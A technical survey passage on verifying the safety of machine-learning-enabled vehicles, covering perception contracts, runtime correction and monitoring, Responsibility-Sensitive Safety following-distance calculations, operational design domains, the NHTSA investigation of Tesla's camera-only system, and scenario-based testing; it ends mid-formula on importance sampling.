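In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) write M as a logical formula that relates true states to estimates, and use two programs to find it. A learner builds a decision tree that permits all the harmless estimates seen on a set of images. A checker then searches for an estimate that the tree permits but that would take the vehicle out of R. If it finds one, the learner adds it as a forbidden example and builds a new tree. The search ends when the checker finds no more such estimates. Rounding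 sometimes made the checker raise false alarms. Where all its alarms were false, Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract, although they acknowledge that this is not strictly a proof.

#### Lane keeping and crop rows

Astorga and colleagues ran their main test on a simulated small electric car that drives at 2.5 to 3 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide. A network called LaneNet estimates the car's distance d from the centre of the lane, in metres, and its heading error ψ, in radians. They combined the true values of d and ψ into one measure of deviation, V = √(d² + ψ²), and at first required that V never grow. No real network could meet this requirement near the centre line, where the slightest error makes the car steer the wrong way. They therefore let V vary freely below 1 and required only that it not grow when it is above 1. Since the car starts at most 1.2 metres from the centre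 and at most 15 degrees off course, V never exceeds 1.23. The car's reference point therefore stays within 1.23 metres of the centre, inside the lane edge at 2 metres.

They collected 24,144 pairs of true values and estimates from simulated roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn, and divided the states into 40 regions. They found a contract for every region when they used the relaxed requirement and the full range of speeds. One of the printed contracts covers a car that is left of the centre and pointing back towards it. This contract limits only errors that would turn the car away from the centre, because an estimate that makes the car steer harder towards the centre does no damage in a single step of 0.05 seconds.

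In 30 regions, every error in the data was harmless. In the other ten, some errors were harmful, mostly where the car was far from the centre and facing away from it. The network often fails there, and the controller then drives the car off the road. The network violates the contracts for these ten regions because they permit only the harmless estimates.

On 800 new simulated drives, the contracts correctly classified errors as harmless or harmful 99.89 per cent of the time in the regions that had looked safe, and 88.57 per cent of the time in the other regions. In a second test, with a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, the figures were 100 and 99.49 per cent. These rates measure the accuracy of the contracts, not the network. If a network made a harmful error on every image and the contract rejected every estimate, the rate would still be 100 per cent.

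#### Measuring conformance

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, took the method to harder systems: an aircraft that lands by camera from 2,300 metres out, and a racing drone that flies through a series of gates. They describe M(x) as a ball whose centre and radius depend on the true state, and fit both to data. Since they expect no real network to conform perfectly, they aim for a conformance rate p, the probability that an estimate falls inside the ball. If a share p̂ of n independently drawn samples conforms, Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

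p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

To estimate the rate to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs ln 20 / (2 × 0.01²), or about 15,000 images. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract fixed before the tester drew the images. Li and colleagues' algorithm fits the contract to the same images, so a careful tester would confirm the rate on new ones.

When a contract was too loose to prove a safe landing, the algorithm narrowed the set of environments and tried again until it found a proof or a counterexample. The result is a list of conditions under which the system is safe, provided the perception component conforms to its contract, and a list of conditions that may make it unsafe, which for the landing system included a low sun.

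In 2025, several groups used conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on a calibration set to bound the errors on new data. The bound holds with a chosen probability if the new data come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Zheng and colleagues cite a version whose bound varies with the vehicle's state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) combines the method with a shield, software that blocks unsafe actions.

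### Correcting the estimate while driving

A perception contract is of no direct use during a drive, because M(x) depends on the true state x, which the car does not know. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore turn the contract round. For an estimate y, they look at all the true states that could have produced it,

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}.

Their software picks the riskiest state that lies in both this set and R, and the controller acts as if the car were in that state. If the camera estimates 30 metres to the car ahead but the true distance could be anything from 22 to 35, the controller acts as if it were 22. This provably keeps the car in R if the network conforms to M and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

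The condition on risk is plausible for distances, because braking hard enough for a gap of 22 metres is also hard enough for 35. It is doubtful for steering. Miao and colleagues use the distance from the lane centre as an example of risk, but by that measure a car near the left edge of its lane and a car near the right edge are equally risky, even though they need opposite steering commands.

They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, on a car that follows another car and keeps its lane. Two networks, YOLOv8n for vehicles and LaneNet for lanes, processed the camera images. Combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With the networks, it completed the nine in clear weather safely, but in all 45 with fog or rain it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of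 these 45 safe, and drives with the correction took on average only 2.8 per cent longer than drives with perfect perception.

Miao and colleagues trace the remaining 12 failures to states outside the set M⁻¹(y). They had learned this set from about 5,000 examples, and on test data it contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. The theorem requires 100 per cent, so it gives no guarantee in about one case in eleven. Whether such a case leads to an accident depends heavily on the rest of the car. With the correction on, one steering controller completed all 15 bad-weather scenarios and another completed only six, with the same networks, weather and learned set. Both networks are small and several years old, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current commercial systems.

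### Missed and invented objects

The contracts so far cover inaccurate numerical estimates. But a perception network can also miss a car entirely, as YOLOv8n did in one scene shown by Miao and colleagues, or report a car that does not exist. A bound such as "within 2 metres" does not cover either case.

The definition of M can handle a missed car if "no car ahead" counts as a possible estimate. In the braking calculation, the controller brakes when it reads 45.3 metres or less, and it must do so before the true distance falls below 43.3 metres. The weakest condition on the network, found by working backwards, is that it reports a distance of 45.3 metres or less at least once before that point. The network may therefore miss the stationary car at 80 metres, or even in every image but one, provided that it reports such a distance for the remaining image in time.

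The same condition permits any number of false detections, because braking for a car that isn't there does not make the vehicle hit the one in front. A network that always reports an obstacle at 5 metres fulfils the contract. To rule this out, the system requirement has to limit unnecessary braking, which can also endanger the driver behind.

Contracts are harder to write for traffic with several road users, because the network outputs a list of objects and the contract has to define which lists are acceptable for which true scenes. If there are three pedestrians and the network reports three, it may still have missed one and counted another twice, so the contract needs a rule for matching reported people to real ones. Engineers could avoid the matching by writing a contract about free space, which requires every part of the road that the network reports as empty to be empty. A missed pedestrian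 would then count as a false report of free space.

Lane markings raise the same problem. In one image from Astorga and colleagues, the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road and drifting towards the middle lane. LaneNet finds only two lanes and places the car in the left one, so the car keeps drifting. It still meets its requirement in that step at low speed, but not at higher speed. The estimate violates the perception contract at both speeds because the contract has to hold for every speed, so a tester can find the fault on a slow drive.

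Correction during the drive does not help much with missed objects. Suppose the network sometimes misses a car 20 metres ahead in fog, and the contract permits this. Then there could be a car 20 metres ahead even when the network reports none. Software that always assumes the riskiest possible state would treat every empty road in fog as occupied and hardly let the vehicle move. The engineers would have to add a sensor that detects the cars the network misses, or not allow the vehicle to drive in fog.

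### Persistent errors and unsampled images

When a component always conforms to its contract, the sequence of its errors does not matter, because each permitted estimate is harmless on its own, but the sequence matters a great deal when the component conforms only some of the time. Like plain accuracy, the conformance rate falls by the same amount whether the failures all occur behind one oddly shaped trailer or are scattered. A test on separately drawn images cannot distinguish the two cases.

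The weakest assumption handles this better because it is a condition on sequences. On the taxiway, one mistaken right turn from the centre is harmless, but a second in a row violates the assumption. Astorga and colleagues leave contracts for image sequences to future work, although they point out that perception systems in vehicles usually combine several images. In such systems, an error can persist because the software retains it, even when the next image is clear.

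The conformance rate also depends on where the images come from, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds it only for the distribution the tester sampled. Astorga and colleagues drew their training images evenly from positions up to 1.2 metres from the lane centre, by day and at dawn, in a simulator. They did not sample the outer 0.8 metres on each side. Their results therefore do not cover night or snow, and they are evidence about real roads only to the extent that simulated images resemble real ones. A rate averaged over all positions can also be high when the rate at some positions is low. If 2 per cent of the samples show a car at the edge of the lane facing outwards, the network could fail on all of them and still reach 98 per cent.

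More samples reduce the statistical uncertainty but do not solve this problem. Astorga and colleagues say that nobody can formally prove conformance. But the contract does replace the vague question of whether the network is good enough with a precise test for each image. It also shows where the network has the least room for error, so testers can concentrate their images there.

### Networks without an interface

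All of this requires the network to output an estimate of something in the world, which the controller then uses. Some developers instead train a single end-to-end network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands or a planned path. Such a network passes no distance estimate from perception to control, so a contract about distances cannot be applied to it. Adding an output that lists the detected objects does not solve this, because the correctness condition assumes that the command depends on the image only through the estimate y. An end-to-end network can list a pedestrian correctly and still drive as if the road were empty.

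The objection is partly right. The commands are still an interface, and engineers can write a contract for them that permits, in each true state x, exactly the commands u for which f(x, u) stays in R. They could test it on images with known true states, just as they would test a perception contract. But without separate perception and planning components, they can't tell whether a bad command came from poor perception or poor planning, and every retraining changes both. They also find errors later, a point Păsăreanu and colleagues make when they compare their monitor, which checks the estimates before the controller acts on them, with shields, which check the controller's actions.

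In their research agenda, Zheng and colleagues propose restoring the interface between perception and planning. Large pretrained networks would interpret the sensor data but not control the vehicle directly. Their output would go into an explicit model of the scene, with objects, positions, relations and rules, and separate software would use that model to plan. A contract for the interface would specify units and coordinates, how long a report stays valid, how uncertain it is and under what conditions it is reliable. For a pedestrian, the network would have to report the evidence for the classification as well as the label. When the conditions for reliability do not hold, it would have to report "unknown" instead of a guess.

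This would make perception contracts possible again, but the scene model contains only what its designers defined symbols for. An end-to-end network may have learned to react to a pedestrian's glance or to a load that is about to slip, while a planner that receives only object types and positions cannot react to either. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the link between observations and symbols is often incomplete in open environments.

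Every translation between representations also needs its own check. As Zheng and colleagues note, a faulty translation can produce correctly formatted output and still invalidate everything that follows. Each "unknown" forces the car to act cautiously, so if the network outputs it often, the car will be slow and sometimes a hazard to the traffic behind.

Strictly separating estimation from action can also remove useful behaviour. According to *VISION-SLS* (2026), control methods that rely on this separation rule out actions taken to gather information, which robots often need when something blocks their view. For example, a driver who cannot see past a parked van edges forward until she can. A planner that takes the scene model as given will not edge forward to see more unless the model also represents what is still unknown about the scene and how moving the car would change that.

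## Assumptions about the road and how they are monitored

The braking calculation assumed that perception had a clear view and that the road allowed the car to decelerate at 6 m/s². No supplier can guarantee either assumption, and no component contract constrains what the driver ahead does. Engineers can restrict where and when the car drives so that such assumptions usually hold, and they can make the car check during the drive whether they still hold.

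### The operational design domain as an assumption

The ODD is the largest assumption of this kind. It is part of the contract for the whole vehicle, so the contract's guarantee does not apply outside it. According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on AI agents with examples from robotics, an ODD covers permission as well as physical ability. A robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it. California's freeway ban also narrowed the ODD of Waymo's cars without changing the cars.

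The conditions a vehicle actually meets form a different set, its operational domain. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) formalises both terms, but usage varies. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), for example, describes the ODD as the conditions a system can encounter in operation. That definition makes it easy to overlook the important question of how often the vehicle meets conditions it was not designed for.

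Suppose a car has one serious accident per million hours inside its ODD and one per thousand hours outside it. If it spends 0.5 per cent of its time outside, its overall rate per hour is

0.995 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.005 × 10⁻³ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶.

This is six times the rate inside the ODD, so a safety case that covers only the ODD would miss about five-sixths of the risk.

A car can leave its ODD on its usual route if fog forms or a road crew closes a lane. The boundary of the ODD may also be unclear. The British Standards Institution published a taxonomy for describing ODDs in 2020 (PAS 1883), and an international standard followed in 2023 (ISO 34503). But according to *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, existing methods do not directly express the ODD in numbers. A car cannot check a condition such as "no heavy rain" until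 someone has defined heavy rain and fitted a sensor that measures it.

With learned components, developers may also not know in advance where the ODD's boundary should be, as *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) notes. They can include "daylight" in the ODD, but only tests can show whether the network works in low winter sun.

### Following distance as a contract with other drivers

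The ODD specifies little about how other people drive. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) filled this gap with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Since no car can rule out being hit by another, they guarantee only that the car never causes a collision. They base this guarantee on the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could harm others.

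RSS has five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where the view is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. The first rule leads to a formula for the minimum following distance d:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

If the result is negative, d is zero. The symbols mean:

- v₁: the speed of the rear car
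- v₂: the speed of the front car
- ρ: the response time of the rear car, before it starts to brake
- a: the most the rear car accelerates during the response time
- b₁: the least deceleration the rear car applies after that
- b₂: the greatest deceleration the front car applies

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during its response time if it is accelerating when the front car brakes. The third term is the rear car's braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

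Let both cars drive at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of at most 2 m/s², braking of at least 6 m/s² by the rear car and braking of at most 8 m/s² by the front car. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 21² / 12 − 20² / 16 = 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres.

If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the last term shrinks from 25 to 20 metres and the rear car needs a gap of 27 metres.

As a contract, the rule assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b₂ and never reverses, and it guarantees that the rear car does not hit the front car. The rear car meets this guarantee by following what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. When the gap falls below d, the rear car may accelerate at a rate of at most a for the time ρ. It must then brake at a rate of at least b₁ until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it may not set off while the gap is unsafe.

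The proof is by induction over time. A collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe, and the formula leaves just enough room at that moment for the proper response to prevent a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to confirm the result for travel along a lane.

The contract also composes easily, because a car can work out the proper response to each neighbour separately, get a limit on its acceleration from each, and obey the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this depends on the wording of the rules. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

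If all drivers followed this contract, each driver's guarantee would make the next driver's assumption true, and there would be no accidents. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS in social terms, as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. On a real road, however, an RSS car relies on drivers who have not agreed to the contract and may not know about b₂. Suppose the RSS car follows at 22 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. If the RSS car does only what the rule requires, it hits the front car at about 7.7 m/s (28 km/h).

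### Parameters, perception and traffic flow

The rear car cannot determine how hard the car in front is able to brake, so someone has to choose a value for b₂, the front car's assumed maximum braking. A higher value makes the assumption safer but the driving more cautious. With no limit on b₂, the rear car has to treat every moving car ahead as stationary and needs a gap of 47 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads.

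Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi, who work at the European Commission's research centre, object to such a rule in their workshop slides *Safety assurance of automated driving systems. Raising the level of ambition* (2020). They argue that it limits how manufacturers can design their cars and that fixed values could hinder innovation. They propose using RSS to decide which accidents a car should have been able to prevent, without prescribing how it drives. They simulated cars cutting in and compared RSS with a Japanese model of an attentive driver and with the criterion in the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping. RSS classed more of the collisions as preventable, although they gave it the longest response time, one second. This is probably because it reacts to sideways movement before the other car enters the lane.

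This proposal answers the objection about design freedom, but someone still has to choose the numbers that determine who is to blame. A regulator could at least base b₂ on measurements of how hard people brake, and publish how often they brake harder than b₂.

The formula also assumes that the distance and speeds are measured correctly. If the car overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s, it will keep a distance of 22 metres when it needs almost 27. Ciuffo and colleagues note that the claim about responsibility leaves out sensor failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that at least two independent sensing systems should detect every object, and that developers can test each system on recorded data. They aim for no more than one fatal accident per billion hours and say about 100,000 hours of data would be enough for these tests.

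If two systems fail independently, each in about one hour out of 32,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the zero-failure formula, each system then needs about 95,000 hours of testing without a failure. But if 1 per cent of one system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as dense fog, the joint failure rate is about 300 times higher, and testing each system separately cannot reveal this.

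A third worry is that cautious cars will obstruct traffic. *Vision Zero* (2019), written by proponents of RSS, replies that RSS was designed to permit agile driving. The calculation supports this claim for this rule. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* compares the formula with the two-second rule taught to learner drivers, which requires 40 metres at 20 m/s. With cars 5 metres long, a lane carries 1,600 cars an hour at that spacing and about 2,670 at the formula's 22 metres. The shorter gap depends on the assumed half-second response and on b₂, so more cautious values would reduce the advantage. The figures also don't cover junctions or merging, where a cautious car may wait a long time for a gap.

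### Which assumptions researchers state

Researchers often prove properties of a controller while taking the sensor data for granted. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) tried to measure how often this happens. They collected 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024, of which 36 were on control, 43 on verification and 25 on assurance during operation. From these they extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

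They used a method from the social sciences called grounded theory, in which researchers develop their categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand. It had three steps:

1. In open coding, they marked each guarantee, the assumptions behind it and anything the paper said about what happens if an assumption fails. They looked for phrases such as "provided that" as well as the word "assume", and left out assumptions that no observation could refute.
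2. In axial coding, they gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, such as "sensing" or "model validity", and each guarantee one or more of nine. They also tried to write every assumption as a formula, and recorded which elements of a formal language it needed.
3. In selective coding, they grouped the 14 assumption tags into four categories.

Assumptions about the model made up 53.8 per cent of the 637 assumption tags. External constraints, which include the environment and other agents, made up 19.0 per cent, and physical conditions 18.7 per cent. Sensing and perception together made up only 8.5 per cent. Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety than of those supporting feasibility or performance. Assumptions about neural networks were rare for every kind of guarantee. Most papers treated a network like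 any other mathematical function and did not state which of its properties the proof needed.

The 8.5 per cent is a share of tags, so it does not mean that over 90 per cent of papers ignore sensing. A paper might need ten modelling assumptions and only one about its sensors. The low share among safety guarantees matters more, because perception errors can easily cause accidents. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin also warn that their corpus probably contains too few papers on perception, that the broad tag for model abstractions may include some sensing assumptions, and that authors may omit assumptions to save space. The survey is therefore better evidence of which assumptions researchers write down than of which ones carmakers check.

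The safety guarantee in one paper in the survey holds only under the explicit assumption that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. While driving, a car can check this assumption by counting the missing measurements.

### What a car can observe

Software that makes such checks is called a runtime monitor. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that a monitor needs a precise statement of the property to check. It also needs data to judge whether the property holds, and some assumptions are much easier to observe than others.

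| Assumption | What the car can observe | When it notices a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The road belongs to the ODD | Its position on a map | Before it enters the road, if the map is up to date |
| At most k of m measurements are missing | When measurements arrive | Immediately |
| The road allows braking at 6 m/s² | Wheel slip, with rain and temperature as hints | Often only when it brakes hard |
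| The car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | The measured deceleration of that car | When that car is already braking |
| The distance estimate is within 2 m | Agreement with other sensors | When the sensors disagree |

If an assumption about the road surface or the driver ahead is violated, the monitor may detect it too late for the car to avoid a crash. Engineers have to add a safety margin for these cases, such as a longer following distance whenever it rains.

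The accuracy of a perception network is also hard to monitor, because the car does not know the true distance. According to *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019), monitors therefore rely on indirect checks, such as whether the current image is very different from the training images. One method stores which of the network's neurons were active for the training images and looks for unfamiliar patterns. However, the network may still read an unfamiliar image correctly or misread a familiar one.

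Another approach compares the parts of the perception system with one another. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) record these comparisons in a diagnostic graph, which software uses to infer whether a part has failed and which one. They tested this in simulation on Apollo Auto, Baidu's driving software.

### Learning a monitor for the ODD

Developers can also learn the boundary of the ODD from the car's behaviour. They then define the ODD as the conditions in which using the learned component does not endanger the car, and train a monitor to predict from recent observations whether the car is about to leave them:

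1. A simulator generates many drives with different weather, light and traffic, and the complete driving software runs in each.
2. For each moment, the developers record what the car's instruments would show and whether the car violates a safety requirement within the next few seconds.
3. A learning algorithm fits a rule, for example a decision tree, that predicts the violation from the instrument readings.
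4. The developers search new simulated drives for wrong predictions, add these to the training data and repeat the fitting until the error rate is low enough.

The simulator provides the exact density of the fog, but the rule may use only what the real car can measure. If the car has no fog sensor, the rule must use a substitute, such as contrast in the camera image.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one dangerous situation in a thousand, the final test must include about 3,000 such situations, and the monitor must catch them all. The result applies only to situations like those in the test. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* assumes in its experiments that the test data represent the ODD, but says that this would need strong justification in practice. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) say in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*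 that designing a monitor rigorously also depends on data from outside the operational domain. Such data are hard to collect because the conditions outside the domain include ones nobody has thought of.

### Switching to a simpler controller

An alarm is useful only if the car can do something safer than carry on. Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable learned controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. Before each command, the monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the car safe if the learned controller kept control until the next check. If so, the car carries out the learned controller's command; otherwise, the simple controller takes over. By induction, the car never reaches a state from which the simple controller cannot recover, as long as the assumptions behind that controller hold.

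The car that needs 43.3 metres to stop from 20 m/s travels 2 metres between checks if the monitor checks ten times a second. The monitor must therefore switch while a stationary obstacle is still at least 45.3 metres away, plus a margin for measurement error.

The simple controller also needs the obstacle's position, which may be missing if the monitor switched because perception failed. The car can still stop along its planned path if its sensors recently showed the next 43.3 metres to be empty and nothing has moved into them since. This works only if the car always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance its sensors can observe.

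When a car leaves its ODD, it should bring itself to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, reports on a Tesla that was standing on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, with driver assistance engaged when another vehicle hit it from behind. The Tesla's driver died, a few weeks after a very similar death in Florida. Whatever made the car stop, the crash shows that standing still in a traffic lane is not safe in itself. A better fallback would drive to the hard shoulder or the next exit, but this takes longer and needs working perception, so it is harder to verify.

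### False alarms and late alarms

According to *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a good monitor makes the system safer without making it less available, and ideally intervenes only when necessary. This is hard because monitors check so often. A monitor that checks every second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks will stop the car needlessly about every 2.8 hours. If the car leaves its ODD once in 100 hours, there will be about 36 false alarms for each correct one. Drivers and operators soon learn to ignore such a monitor, and each needless stop is a risk to the traffic behind.

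Developers can reduce false alarms by waiting for three positive checks in a row, but this delays a real alarm by two seconds, or 40 metres at 20 m/s. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, splits such delays into steps in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asks how long the car takes to recognise an obscured view after the obstruction appears, how soon after that it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert the system disengages. If recognition took 1 second, the alert another 0.5 and the driver's reaction 1.5, a car at 20 m/s would travel 60 metres before the driver braked, and another 33 metres while braking at 6 m/s².

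### A monitor that uses the failing sensor

Suppose glare hides a white trailer, so that the camera image looks exactly like an empty road under a pale sky, and the perception network reports no obstacle. A monitor that receives only this image cannot distinguish the two situations. If it raises no alarm on the empty road, it also raises none in front of the trailer, however it is trained. But glare and dust often leave traces, such as overexposed pixels or low contrast, that a monitor can learn to recognise.

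The letter to Tesla is part of an investigation into a system with this weakness. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a driver-assistance system with the human driver as the fallback. It relies entirely on cameras, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect degraded camera visibility. NHTSA lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

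In March 2026 the agency moved the investigation to its next stage, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The agency has not established a defect, and it does not say that the monitor failed because it shared the cameras, but the reported pattern is what one would expect from such a design. In July NHTSA requested documents that included material behind an internal Tesla paper titled "Radar Saves Us".

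A radar would help in the trailer example because glare does not affect it. If the radar reports an object 40 metres ahead and the camera reports none, the monitor can detect that one of them is wrong but not which one, because the radar may have picked up a metal sign above the road. The car may hit a trailer if it ignores the radar reading, but braking for every such reading would sometimes make it brake for a sign. The second sensor therefore helps the monitor detect more failures but also causes some false alarms.

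## Driving scenarios and their place in vehicle approval

Developers have to find out how the whole car behaves in traffic long before it checks its assumptions on a public road. They choose or construct the traffic for these tests and describe it in scenarios. Vehicle authorities now also treat scenario tests as evidence, so the choice of scenarios affects which cars a manufacturer may sell.

### Scenes, scenarios and categories

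Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues (2015) defined the basic terms in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*. A scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather and each road user's position and speed. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, with the actions and events that lead from each scene to the next. For example, a car in the next lane with its indicator on is part of a scene, and what happens over the following ten seconds is a scenario.

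A scenario category contains all scenarios of one kind, such as "a car cuts in from the left". Categories can overlap, since a cut-in during heavy rain belongs to both the cut-in and rain categories.

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, distinguish three levels of detail:

- A *functional scenario* describes the events in words, so that experts can discuss them.
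- A *logical scenario* names the quantities that can vary and gives each one a range, sometimes with a probability distribution.
- A *concrete scenario* gives every quantity an exact value, so that a simulator can run it.

For a cut-in, the functional scenario might be "On a dry, straight motorway, a car in the left lane moves into the automated car's lane just ahead of it, and then brakes to take an exit." The other two levels add numbers, which are illustrative here.

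| Quantity | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 15–30 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Speed of the other car | 10–30 m/s | 18 m/s |
| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 5–50 m | 15 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2–6 s | 3 s |
| Time from entering the lane to braking | 0–3 s | 1 s |
| Deceleration of the other car | 0–8 m/s² | 4 m/s² |

Suppose the automated car keeps its speed until half a second after the other car starts to brake, and then slows at 6 m/s². The gap has shrunk to 13 metres when the other car starts to brake. From then, the other car needs 18² / (2 × 4) = 40.5 metres to stop and the automated car needs 43.3, so they stop about 10 metres apart, after the gap has fallen as low as 7.5 metres. If the pass criterion is only that the automated car must not collide, it passes.

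If the other car instead brakes at 6 m/s² and everything else stays the same, it stops within 27 metres, and the automated car hits it with a speed difference of 5 m/s (18 km/h). Collisions begin at a deceleration of about 5.3 m/s². Both runs belong to the same logical scenario, so saying that a car "passes the cut-in scenario" has no clear meaning unless the values are given. Ten values for each of the six quantities give a million combinations.

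### Where scenarios come from

Developers can start by having experts systematically combine road layouts, manoeuvres and weather and ask what could go wrong in each case. Engineers will quickly think of cut-ins, but they are much less likely to think of a lorry carrying traffic lights to a building site. Experts also have little basis for estimating how often a situation occurs, which matters for calculating risk later.

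Accident records show which situations injure people. Germany, for example, has a database of accidents that investigators reconstructed in detail. But nearly all the drivers in such records are human, and their accidents often involve alcohol, tiredness or distraction. An automated car may have different accidents, such as being hit from behind after it brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. The records also leave out most near misses, including those in which a skilful driver prevented an accident.

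Recorded driving supplies the frequencies that experts and accident records lack. In *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) used drones to film traffic on German motorways. They recorded about 110,000 vehicles travelling a total of 45,000 kilometres and making 5,600 lane changes. That is plenty for measuring ordinary lane changes, but a recording of this length would contain only about 0.1 injury crashes at the human rate of 3.77 per million miles that El Español gives for Waymo's service areas, and motorways are generally safer per mile than city streets. The recorded drivers were also reacting to other human drivers, and some may behave differently around a car with nobody at the wheel.

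Search algorithms can look for scenarios that are missing from the recordings. The algorithm runs a concrete scenario in a simulator, measures how close the car came to a collision, and changes the parameter values to make the next run more dangerous. It can find combinations that no expert would have proposed, such as a moderate cut-in exactly when the road curves. But it can vary only the quantities it has been given. If the logical scenario has no parameter for the colour of a trailer, the search will never find that the camera misses white trailers. It may also return scenarios in which no car could avoid a collision, or that exploit a flaw in the simulator.

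*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes scenario-based testing as three steps that many practitioners follow: generating scenarios, simulating them and analysing the results. It warns that finding the right parameters for the system, its surroundings and its expected behaviour takes considerable effort. Using several sources of scenarios helps because they miss different situations, but a situation that is rare, has caused no harm so far and is hard to imagine can be missing from all of them. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) also identifies completeness as a difficulty of the scenario approach.

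### Scenarios as programs

*Scenic* (Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a programming language in which a short program describes a whole set of concrete scenarios, so that nobody has to write each one by hand. The program for the cut-in would place two cars on a map, give each one a behaviour and leave some quantities random. The line `gap = Range(5, 50)` makes the software draw a new gap uniformly between 5 and 50 metres for every run. The word `require` adds a condition, and the software discards any draw that violates it. In later versions, a program can also describe how road users act over time. For example, a simulated driver can keep to the left lane until the gap reaches the value drawn for that run, and then change lanes.

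Positions can be relative, such as "ahead of the automated car" or "on a lane", so the same program works on different maps. The program is in effect a logical scenario with a probability distribution, and each draw from that distribution is a concrete scenario. Vin and colleagues' ScenicProver builds on this language.

The programmer chooses the distribution. `Range(5, 50)` makes a gap between 5 and 10 metres as likely as one between 45 and 50. This is convenient for finding problems but almost certainly doesn't match real traffic. Whether the mismatch matters depends on what the tester wants to learn.

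### Finding failures and estimating their rate

For falsification, the tester doesn't need to know how common a dangerous situation is. In the cut-in example, a search might raise the other car's deceleration to 8 m/s², find a collision in its first run and then try similar scenarios. If 120 of its 200 runs end in a collision, the developers have 120 examples to study. This 60 per cent rate is not an estimate of how often the car crashes in cut-ins, because the algorithm chose the runs for being dangerous.

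To estimate the failure rate, a tester needs to know how often each set of values occurs. If recordings show that the other car brakes harder than 5.3 m/s² in one of every 1,000 such cut-ins, and the other values stay fixed, the car collides in 0.1 per cent of them. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, a tester needs 96 collisions to estimate this rate to within 20 per cent, which takes about 96,000 simulations if scenarios are drawn at their natural frequency.

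*Importance sampling* takes far fewer. The tester draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and gives each of them less weight. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. With n simulated scenarios x₁ to xₙ, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

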